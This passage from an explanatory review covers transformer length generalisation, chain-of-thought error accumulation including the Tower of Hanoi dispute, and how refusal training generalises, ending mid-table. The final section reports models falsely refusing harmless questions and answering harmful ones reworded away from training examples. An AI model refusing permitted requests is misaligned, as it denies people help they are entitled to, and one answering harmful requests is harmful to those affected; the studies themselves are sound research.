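In a string of *n* 1s, every count at the first level is either *n* or zero, so each comparison is an inequality such as 3*n* − 5 ≥ *n* + 40, which is false up to *n* = 22 and true from then on. Any inequality of this kind stays true or stays false once *n* is large enough. If the program then counts how often the inequality held, the new count eventually either stops growing or rises by one with each token, so comparisons at the next level also stop changing. However many levels the program has, it therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings of 1s. The correct answer for parity changes with every additional 1, so no such program can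 compute parity for all lengths.

A fuller version of C-RASP can use some information about positions. For example, a program can test whether a position is even or check the token a fixed distance back. This is enough to test whether the number of 1s is even in strings that contain only 1s, because that number is the string's length. But other strings have long, equal runs of 0s between the 1s. If the runs are the right length, every 1 is in the same kind of position and has only 0s nearby, so the extra operations provide no useful information and the first argument applies again.

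Copying strings with repeated tokens and adding *n*-digit numbers are impossible for a different reason. Suppose a program has to copy 1,000 random bits. When it starts writing, it can carry forward only a fixed number of counts, and a count of up to 1,000 holds about 10 bits. Doubling the string's length doubles the information the program needs but adds only one bit to each count, so no fixed number of counts is enough for all lengths.

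These results apply to transformers with no positional encoding or with one learned vector for each position. They are consistent with McLeish and colleagues' success on addition, because Abacus embeddings encode which column each digit belongs to.

### An idealised learner

Huang and colleagues also proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner considers the transformers that give the right output on every input of up to *n*/2 tokens, and chooses one that is close to the simplest. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the precision and size of the weights, and how strongly the network attends to distant positions. If the rule has a C-RASP program, then once *n* is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input of up to *n* tokens.

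The proof works by elimination. The limit on complexity leaves finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input, and the learner rejects it once the training lengths include that input. After the learner has rejected all the wrong algorithms, only correct ones remain.

Unlike the training the theorem assumes, real training doesn't use every possible input, find the simplest solution or apply this particular measure of complexity. The theorem also doesn't prove that a transformer must fail on a rule without a program.

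The predictions nevertheless did well in experiments. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. They used 17 simple formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers handled the longer inputs for the 13 and failed on the four. One of the four contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. A person can check this easily, but C-RASP can't pick out the most recent relevant symbol. The researchers chose their training settings partly by performance on inputs of up to 100 tokens, so the success on longer inputs shows what a transformer can do with some tuning.

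*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying what such transformers can do. It also uses an extension of C-RASP for vocabularies that grow with the input, and this extension has a similar guarantee for an idealised learner.

### How long is long enough?

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success from some length onwards but gives no way to calculate that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no general method of calculating it exists.

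Their idealised learner receives the right answer for every string up to some length *N*, and an upper limit on the size of the correct program. It then searches all programs within that limit for one that gives those answers. To be certain of the result, it needs an *N* large enough that any two of these programs that behave differently disagree on at least one string of up to *N* tokens. Yang and colleagues showed that no algorithm can calculate such an *N* from the size limit, even for programs of depth two.

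The proof uses a known result about Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Yang and colleagues turned each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if it encodes a solution, where the number of *x*'s in the string is the value of *x*.

Addition is easy to encode, because the program only has to check that the number of *x*'s plus the number of *y*'s equals the number of *z*'s. Multiplication needs a pattern. For 2 × 3 = 6, the string is

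`xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY`

The string contains two *x*'s, three *y*'s and six *z*'s. (The spaces are only for readability.) At each *y*, the program checks that the count of *z*'s so far exceeds the count of *Z*'s by the number of *x*'s, and at each *Y* it checks that the two counts are equal again. Every block must therefore contain exactly as many *z*'s as there are *x*'s.

Anyone who could calculate *N* could use it to solve Hilbert's problem. They would run the equation's program and a program that rejects everything on every string of up to *N* tokens. Any disagreement would reveal a solution, and complete agreement would prove there is none. Since no algorithm can decide whether a solution exists for every equation, no algorithm can calculate *N*.

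The result also holds for transformers with two or more layers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. It means that no single formula based only on a program's size can give the length of training inputs needed to guarantee success on every rule of that size. A network may still learn a particular rule, such as majority, perfectly well, and earlier work by Thomas Chen and colleagues gives computable bounds on the length needed for programs of depth one and some of depth two.

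Real computers also round the numbers inside attention. Yang and colleagues proved that this rounding makes the bound computable, because a fixed-precision transformer can count only up to a limit. It can check whether an input contains at least five *a*'s, but it can't compare two counts that can grow without limit, so it can't solve majority at every length.

Yang and colleagues rewrote each program for such a transformer using only statements about what came earlier. For example, "at least three *a*'s" becomes "an *a*, with an *a* before it, and another before that". The rewritten program can be exponentially longer, since a number with 20 binary digits can require about a million nested statements. An earlier theorem shows that any program of this kind that accepts at least one string accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the program's length. They applied this theorem to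 a program that accepts exactly the strings on which two others disagree, and showed that the necessary training length is at most exponential in the size of the original programs.

In the worst case, the input length needed to identify a rule is exponential in the length of its program. For example, a short program can accept the string of exactly 1,000,000 *a*'s and nothing else. To distinguish it from a program that accepts nothing, the learner has to see that string. Rules like this are contrived, so the bound is a poor guide to how long the examples must be for a typical rule.

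### Longer examples can replace many short ones

There are more than a million strings of 20 bits, so showing a learner every string is impractical even at modest lengths. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) therefore asked in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* how well a learner does with a random sample, and whether more examples or longer ones help more.

One task is to decide whether a string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. A random 15-letter string does so only about three times in a million, so a large sample of such strings may include no positive examples. For random 50-letter strings, the chance is about 60%.

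Henry and colleagues studied fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. The correct rule is one that some transformer of this kind can carry out, and the learner must find a transformer that fits all the training examples. They considered a learner that tries random weights until it finds a fit and another that may choose any fit. They proved that, with high probability, the error rate on random strings at least as long as those in training is at most

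error ≤ ρ*B* / (*N* · *a*), where *a* = Pr(Bin(*K*, 1/*s*) ≥ *C*)

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *K* is their maximum length, *s* is the number of symbols in the alphabet and ρ is *s*/(*s* − 1). *B* grows with the size of the transformers and the confidence required. *C* is a length such that two transformers that agree on every string of up to *C* tokens must agree on all strings. Bin(*K*, 1/*s*) is the number of successes in *K* independent trials, each with a 1/*s* chance of success.

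The formula follows from how a fixed-precision transformer changes as it reads. To compare the learned transformer with the correct one, Henry and colleagues tracked a state that can move forward but never back and becomes final after at most *C* moves. Each random token has at least a 1/*s* chance of causing the next move. So at least a fraction *a* of training strings reach a final state, and only those strings show how the transformers will compare on much longer inputs.

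For *s* = 2 and *C* = 10, the table shows how many examples would give the same bound as 1,000 examples of length 20.

| Training length *K* | *a* | Examples needed | Total tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 602,000 | 6,000,000 |
| 12 | 0.019 | 30,500 | 370,000 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 3,900 | 58,000 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 660 | 17,000 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 600 | 18,000 |

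At length 10, a string reaches a final state only if all ten tokens cause a move, and the probability of that is 1/1,024. Doubling the length to 20 therefore helps as much as having about 600 times as many examples. Beyond about 25 tokens, extra length helps little because most strings already reach a final state. Below 10, *a* is zero and the formula gives no guarantee, however many examples there are.

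A value of *C* = 10 is far too small for a real network. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds involve very large constants and don't yet give realistic numbers. But they proved a matching lower bound for some rules and kinds of data, so the trade-off isn't just a result of loose bounds.

They then trained ordinary transformers on three kinds of task: the alphabet task, detecting a given number of alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s, and listing the symbols that had followed the current symbol earlier in the string. Harder versions needed longer examples and more of them, as the theory predicts. Training on longer strings often greatly reduced the number of examples needed for good accuracy on strings five times as long. The size of the network being trained mattered less than the theory suggests.

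Henry and colleagues kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the experiments don't show how often training produces a perfect fit. They also tested only tasks from the limited class that their theory covers. Addition is outside that class, though training on longer sums greatly helped there too.

### Testing seven theories

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. They worked out whether tasks are easy or hard under each theory, proving new results where the answer was unknown, and then tested the predictions in three kinds of experiment.

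The first experiment tested whether small transformers could learn a task when the training and test inputs were the same size. The second trained them on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For this second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues combined three network sizes with nine positional encodings and trained each combination from five random seeds, for 135 runs per task. A task counted as easy if at least one run scored above 90% at every size, on a scale where 0% is chance. In the third experiment, five pretrained language models attempted the tasks without writing out any reasoning.

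The table shows how many predictions were right. The last row, for comparison, gives the score for simply calling every task hard.

| Theory | Main assumption | Same size (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Language models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Attention only counts | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | Each head attends to one token, looking only backwards | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC⁰ | Each head attends to one token, in either direction | 12 | 8 | 8 |
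| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later tokens | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | The network is a circuit of fixed depth that can count | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | Tokens exchange messages in a fixed number of rounds | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | Rules that depend on every token are hard to learn | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | – | 11 | 10 | 15 |

No theory was always right. Of the theories that covered all the tasks, C-RASP did best and was the only one to beat the blanket guess on longer inputs. None of the theories beat that guess for language models.

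Predictions that a task was hard were more reliable than predictions that it was easy. In the test on longer inputs, 27 of the seven theories' 34 predictions that a task was hard were right, compared with only 33 of their 68 predictions that a task was easy. This is partly because most of the tasks turned out to be hard. It is also to be expected, because a proof that a task is easy often consists of weights that someone has worked out by hand, and training may never find them. Some theories don't even have such a proof, and class a task as easy only because they don't rule it out.

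The small transformers easily extended the majority task to inputs of 256 tokens. This contradicts the theories in which each head attends to a single token, since such heads can't combine information from the whole input. The language models got majority right at some short lengths but not at 128.

The small transformers failed on parity, as C-RASP predicts, but probably for a different reason, because they couldn't learn even the training data. Their accuracy on 65,536 eight-bit training examples was between 50% and 59%, although only 256 different eight-bit strings exist. The sensitivity theory explains this better. Changing any bit changes the answer to parity, and the theory shows that good weights for such rules are isolated from one another, so training is unlikely to reach them. Training can still succeed, since Anil and colleagues' pretrained models learned parity within their training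 range.

The C-RASP prediction was wrong for a task called *k*-hop induction. In the string "c d a c b a", one hop starts from the final *a*, finds the previous *a*, and moves to the *c* that follows it. A second hop finds the *c* before that and moves to *d*. Even one hop counts as hard under C-RASP, because its form of attention weighs all tokens equally and can't search for a particular one. But 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding produced a network that extended one hop to inputs of 256 tokens. Huang and colleagues had shown that C-RASP can handle some similar tasks if it can look back a fixed distance, so the wrong prediction may partly depend on the version of C-RASP used.

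With more hops, C-RASP's prediction was right and the other theories' predictions were wrong. On inputs the same size as those in training, the small transformers solved two hops only at the smallest size, eight, and never solved three. A network that can search for one token might still fail at two hops because the combination is hard to learn, so the correct prediction again doesn't confirm the explanation.

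Results on bracket matching can depend heavily on the test. Every theory that applies classes the task as easy when the nesting has a fixed maximum depth. Huang and colleagues' transformers extended such tasks to three times the training length, but Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed at eight times. With unlimited nesting and one kind of bracket, only one of the 27 combinations produced any success, and in that one only one of the five seeds succeeded. This counts as a success for C-RASP, but a developer who trained a single network would almost certainly have seen it fail.

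No single type of positional encoding worked on longer inputs for every task. Encodings based on sines and cosines worked for looking up the item at a given position, and relative encodings worked for one-hop induction. Only a network without positional encoding worked for brackets with unlimited nesting. None of the seven theories predicts which encoding will suit which task.

The language models succeeded up to size 128 on only two kinds of task, both of which reduce to checking whether a single item is present. They failed on some tasks that small specialised transformers solved, but succeeded at finding a connection in a graph, which the small transformers couldn't learn. Their training evidently matters as well as their design. These failures apply only to immediate answers. When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 reason first, it solved most of the tasks at size 128.

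## Do written reasoning steps let models solve longer problems?

Most of the transformers in the last two sections had to answer directly, but a language model can first write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, illustrates why this could help. For the string 1 0 1 1, a model can write "odd" for the first bit, then "odd", "even" and "odd" for the others. Each word depends only on the previous word and the current bit. A string of a thousand bits needs a thousand steps, but the model has already practised each kind of step on short strings.

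The model still has to find the right bit as the text gets longer, and it has to get nearly every step right.

### How small errors add up

Errors compound over many steps, as He and colleagues pointed out. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single mistake ruins the answer, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 100 steps, this probability is 0.37 if *p* is 0.99 and 0.90 if *p* is 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this formula for the length at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. The last column gives this length for a success rate of 50%.

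| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | about 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 6,930 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the model solve problems about ten times as long with the same reliability.

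Real steps are not independent. A model may correct an earlier mistake, which makes long problems easier than the formula predicts. A mistake may instead make later ones more likely. Problems also vary in difficulty. If a model never errs on half of its problems and gets 98% of steps right on the rest, it averages 99% per step but completes 57% of 100-step problems, rather than the 37% the formula predicts.

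### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues represented problems such as multiplication as graphs, in which nodes are partial results and arrows connect each result to the calculations that use it. For 7 × 49, the nodes include 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 40 = 280, and arrows lead from both to their sum, 343. Longer numbers need bigger graphs, so a model has more chances to make a mistake. Researchers still cite the paper for the view that transformers do worse on problems that require more steps.

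The dispute intensified in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one.

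A short rule solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. To move *n* disks, a solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. With ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so. Giving the models the algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help. Past the point of collapse, they wrote less reasoning, although they were well under their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

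The fall in accuracy is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a small, constant error rate would produce a similar fall. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles. If its errors were independent and it never recovered from one, its accuracy per move was about 99.33%. The table applies the same rate to puzzles of other sizes.

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
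| 6 | 63 | 65% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

With a constant error rate, a model could have learned the rule and still fail abruptly at nine disks, as DeepSeek-R1 did. A constant error rate would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help. But it doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles. Nor does it easily explain why Claude got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with twelve disks.

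Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the experiments had mostly measured limits on output. Some models wrote that they were cutting a solution short to keep it from getting too long. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which has 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials.

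This reply is only partly convincing. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so the 64,000 available tokens would have been enough for about twelve disks. He acknowledged that most models failed well before that. The program is also a standard textbook example. Writing it shows that a model knows the rule, but not that it can carry out hundreds of moves.

Lawsen's other objection was correct. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

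In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than twelve disks. They pointed out that the models had already failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's word choices to test whether an unlucky choice somewhere in a long answer had caused the failure. The model's performance then collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks.

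Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the position the model had reached, and it still failed at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no Tower of Hanoi answer reached its 30,000-token limit. Output limits therefore can't be the main explanation for the failures. But splitting up the answer does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right, so the Gemini experiment doesn't distinguish between a model that lacks the rule and one that occasionally makes mistakes.

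The river crossing results were very different, and length alone was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini had little trouble with the three-pair puzzle that the earlier models had failed to solve. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. Its hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few valid solutions.

### Carrying out a plan the model already has

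The models may have already seen the Tower of Hanoi puzzles in training. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoids this problem by training language models from scratch on artificial data. It varies the task, length and format of the test problems, and describes written reasoning as brittle when these differ from the training data. Writing steps is a learned behaviour, so it can also fail to generalise.

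Sinha and colleagues instead tested existing large models on a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs many common words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word and has to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the words apple, chair, apple should produce totals of 12, −28 and −16.

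When answering without written reasoning, nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of the sequences. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, although the task never got harder.

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell over successive turns, so the independence assumption was wrong here. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They suggest that because models have learned to predict likely text, a record full of errors makes them more likely to produce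 another. Larger models were no less prone to this.

Reasoning models were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way. Written reasoning also let models handle many more words in a single turn:

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning | fewer than 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version | over 100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 432 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | over 2,100 |

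If the last figure is the length at which GPT-5 succeeded half the time, the formula gives it an accuracy of about 99.97% per step. These models date from 2025. The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is good evidence that writing out steps can let a model carry out a procedure for much longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that the Tower of Hanoi failures were also failures of execution, since the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. That seems the most natural explanation of the early moves, but it doesn't explain why the models reduced their effort.

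### Clean chains and contradictions

More recent open models do well on some very long chains. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen of them on rules of the form "if A then B", "if B then C" and so on, with meaningless names in place of the letters. The models had to say whether the last item followed from the first. With 128 rules, all seven instruction-tuned models, which usually answer directly, were right every time. Seven of the nine reasoning models scored 95% or more, and the other two scored 85% and 70%.

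This is weaker evidence for written reasoning than it looks. The correct answer was always "True", so a model that ignored the rules and always answered "True" would have scored perfectly. The instruction-tuned models could write at most 128 tokens, too few to spell out 128 steps. Only the reasoning models had room to write out the chain, and they made all the errors at that length.

Irrelevant rules caused some errors. When Islam and colleagues mixed up to 128 of them with a chain of four relevant rules, most models remained reliable, but a few fell to 80% accuracy or lower. Contradictions caused far more errors. In that test, the models received five rules leading from the first item to the last, plus a statement that an item in the middle was false. The expected answer was "Indeterminate".

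| | Clean chain of 128 rules | Chain of five rules with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 100% | 0–0.3% |
| Reasoning models | 70–100% | 8–73% |

The instruction-tuned models usually answered "True", as they had on the clean chains. They may have overlooked the contradiction or just favoured that answer. The instructions never told the models to choose "Indeterminate" when the statements conflicted, and Islam and colleagues caution that some models may have understood the label differently. Still, the test shows that a perfect score on clean chains of 128 steps doesn't carry over to a five-step chain in which the model must check whether its premises are compatible.

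### Steps that involve going back

Some problems can be solved by a clean chain of steps, each following from the one before. Others require search, where the solver tries a possibility and, if it fails, goes back to try another. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) compared the two kinds. Patel wrote programs that solve nine types of puzzle, turned the programs' steps into text, and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter language model on that text. (A different Patel led the SCAN experiments with extra verbs.)

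The model reached about 99% accuracy or better on four types of problem where each line can be calculated from what came before, such as unit conversion. It did far worse on cryptarithms, sums in which symbols stand for unknown digits. A search program solved 71% of the main type of cryptarithm, but the model solved only 1% to 7% across eleven ways of writing out the search. Reinforcement learning didn't fix the problem.

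The model had learned to write steps that looked like a search, but not how to search. Its arithmetic was correct on 97–100% of lines, but its decisions to keep or reject a possibility were right only 16–57% of the time. In one case it needed a product ending in 4, correctly worked out that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and rejected the option anyway. Accuracy rose from 3% to 57% when Patel revealed which digit each symbol stood for, removing most of the need to search.

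The puzzles came from a public competition, and the winner solved them another way, by having the model memorise 4,205 candidate patterns and check them. So the failure of this way of teaching a search doesn't mean that a model can't learn the task. The parity example at the start of this section is of the easier kind, because a solver never has to backtrack.

### When longer reasoning makes errors grow

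Errors can accumulate one at a time, as in the *p*ⁿ formula, but they can also grow or shrink when each step builds on the previous result. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) analyse this mathematically in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, using a small attention model that learns to fit a linear equation to data. Its chain of thought is a series of improving estimates, each calculated from the last by a step of gradient descent, which adjusts the estimate to reduce its error. The model is trained on chains of *K* steps and tested on longer ones.

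To see what can go wrong, take one part of the estimate, *z*, and suppose that every step multiplies it by *r* and adds a fixed amount *b*:

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *r z*ₜ + *b*

The table starts from zero with *b* = 0.1.

| Steps | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5 | 116 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10 | 13,780 |

Correct gradient descent behaves like the first column, where each step shrinks earlier errors and the estimate settles. When *r* is 1, the error added at each step never shrinks, so the estimate drifts steadily and its squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. Takanami and Pehlevan call this error accumulation. When *r* is greater than 1, each step enlarges earlier errors and the total grows exponentially, which they call error amplification. The three cases look much alike over ten steps, so a test on short chains could easily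 miss the difference.

They also calculate how much training the model needs to avoid both problems. Let *M* be the number of training problems, *D* the number of unknown values in each equation and *L* the number of data points supplied with each problem. For very large problems, the model learns the correct rule, and can continue it beyond *K* steps, if

*M*(*K* − 1) / *D* > max(1, *D* / *L*)

The formula has *K* − 1 because every chain starts from an estimate of zero, so its first step doesn't show how to use an earlier estimate. If *D* is 100 and each problem has at least 100 data points, the model needs just over 50 problems with three-step chains, or just over 25 with five-step chains. With only 50 data points per problem, it needs twice as many problems. Longer chains can therefore reduce the number of problems needed, as long as the extra steps contain new information.

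When each problem has fewer data points than unknowns, adding training chains can make the model worse before it learns the right rule. With few chains, it mostly repeats the same adjustment, and its error accumulates slowly. With somewhat more, it starts to use its previous estimate, but in the wrong way, and the error can grow exponentially. Takanami and Pehlevan also saw performance worsen before it improved when they trained less restricted attention models.

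The theory covers linear equations and a model that has access only to its latest estimate, so the model can't check its earlier steps for mistakes. A language model can, and Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models seemed to benefit from doing something similar. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining how long reasoning can go wrong than for predicting when a particular language model will fail.

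### Longer tasks in practice

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Models can complete much longer tasks than they could three years earlier, but this isn't a strict test of length generalisation, because the public doesn't know how long the tasks in their training were. A model that completes a 16-hour task may have extended what it learned from shorter tasks or trained on tasks just as long.

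## Do refusals learned from a few hundred examples hold for new kinds of request?

Refusal examples can cover only a small share of the combinations of topic, wording, language and setting, so most refusals depend on generalisation. Unlike addition, the norm of declining harmful requests has no exact definition, and a model can wrongly refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones.

### What 256 examples teach

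In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and no earlier training as assistants. They used 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. When the safe replies contained both a refusal and a reason for it, the trained models answered at most 3% of each of two sets of plainly harmful questions.

The models probably learned most of what they know about what is harmful during pretraining, since 256 examples are too few to teach it. Fine-tuning taught them to act on that knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B did about as well without fine-tuning when its prompt contained general safety instructions and five worked examples, three of them about harmful requests.

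A typical safe reply starts with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", then gives a reason. Kim and Kim made versions of the same 256 replies with only the stock refusal, only the reason, or both. They then tested the models on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. The ranges in the table cover the two sets of harmful questions.

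| Training replies | Llama, harmful answered | Llama, harmless answered | Mistral, harmful answered | Mistral, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 2–3% | 46% | 1–5% | 55% |
| Stock refusal and reason | 2% | 40% | 0–1% | 52% |
| Reason | 2–6% | 65% | 4–6% | 76% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4–5% | 75% | 6–8% | 84% |

All the versions taught the models to refuse harmful questions, but those with a stock refusal also made them refuse far more harmless ones. The grading exaggerates this problem somewhat, because it counted an answer to a harmless question as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or warning. The pattern also held for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which answered 52% of the harmless questions after training on both the stock refusal and the reasons, and 71% after training on the reasons alone.

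More examples of stock refusals made Llama-3.1-8B worse. The next table shows how many harmless questions it answered.

| Safety examples | Stock refusal | Stock refusal and reason | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

After training on 256 examples, Llama refused nearly all of the harmful questions. With 2,048 examples, it answered at most 2% of them, but the additional stock refusals mostly taught it to refuse harmless questions as well.

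### Refusing what looks similar

False refusals suggest that a model refuses requests because their wording resembles that of harmful ones. For example, "Where can I shoot a good photo?" shares the word "shoot" with questions about shooting people, and a rule based on that word fits the harmful training examples.

To test this, Kim and Kim chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and made a version of the training data for each. In each version, they added stock refusals only to the roughly 51 replies to requests containing that word. The other replies gave only reasons. They then asked Llama 50 harmless questions for each word. The table shows how many it answered. The middle column averages the four versions in which the stock refusals were added for a different word.

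| Word in the question | No stock refusals | Stock refusals for another word | Stock refusals for this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 83% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 66% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 89% | 72% |

For four of the words, false refusals rose only when that word was paired with the stock refusals. The exception was money, which Llama answered fewer questions about whichever word was paired with them. Some of the differences are only three or four questions out of 50, but Mistral, Gemma and Qwen also answered fewer questions about each word when it was paired with the stock refusals.

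The problem extends beyond the language of refusal. When Kim and Kim began every safe reply with "Thank you for asking!" and followed it with a reason, Llama answered 45% of the harmless questions, compared with 65% without the greeting. The model may easily learn to associate any fixed opening with suspicious words. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised Llama's score from 40% to 55% but did not change Gemma's.

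A developer with more data can avoid much of this. Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of the harmless questions and only 4–7% of the harmful ones. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), the older tests of false refusal are now so easy that they don't distinguish well between recent models.

In current products, a refusal may also come from outside the model. On a harder test, OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the false refusals came from the classifier, so they are not evidence about what the model learned.

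### New wording

The opposite error is to answer a harmful request because it doesn't look like the ones in training. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found that models including GPT-4 often failed to refuse ordinary prompts that were close in meaning to requests they did refuse. They suggest that refusals may depend too much on surface features and too little on what the user wants.

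That would explain both kinds of error, because a model that refuses whatever resembles its training examples will refuse some harmless questions that use the same words as those examples and answer some harmful ones that don't. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current model fails this way.

### New languages

Much of the refusal behaviour carries over when a request is translated from English into another language. Translation replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so a rule based on English words should fail completely.

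Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They took two Llama models from which other developers had removed most of the original refusals and trained them on pairs of replies to harmful requests. The preferred reply in each pair was a refusal. One training set contained 2,889 pairs in English, and another contained 2,889 pairs in each of the 12 languages.

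The test had 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 languages, with 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Training in English therefore covered every kind of harm but only one-twelfth of the combinations of harm and language. The table gives the average share of requests that received a harmful answer. The six better-resourced languages, which have more training text, are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The other six are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

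| Refusal training | 8B, better-resourced | 8B, other six | 70B, better-resourced | 70B, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
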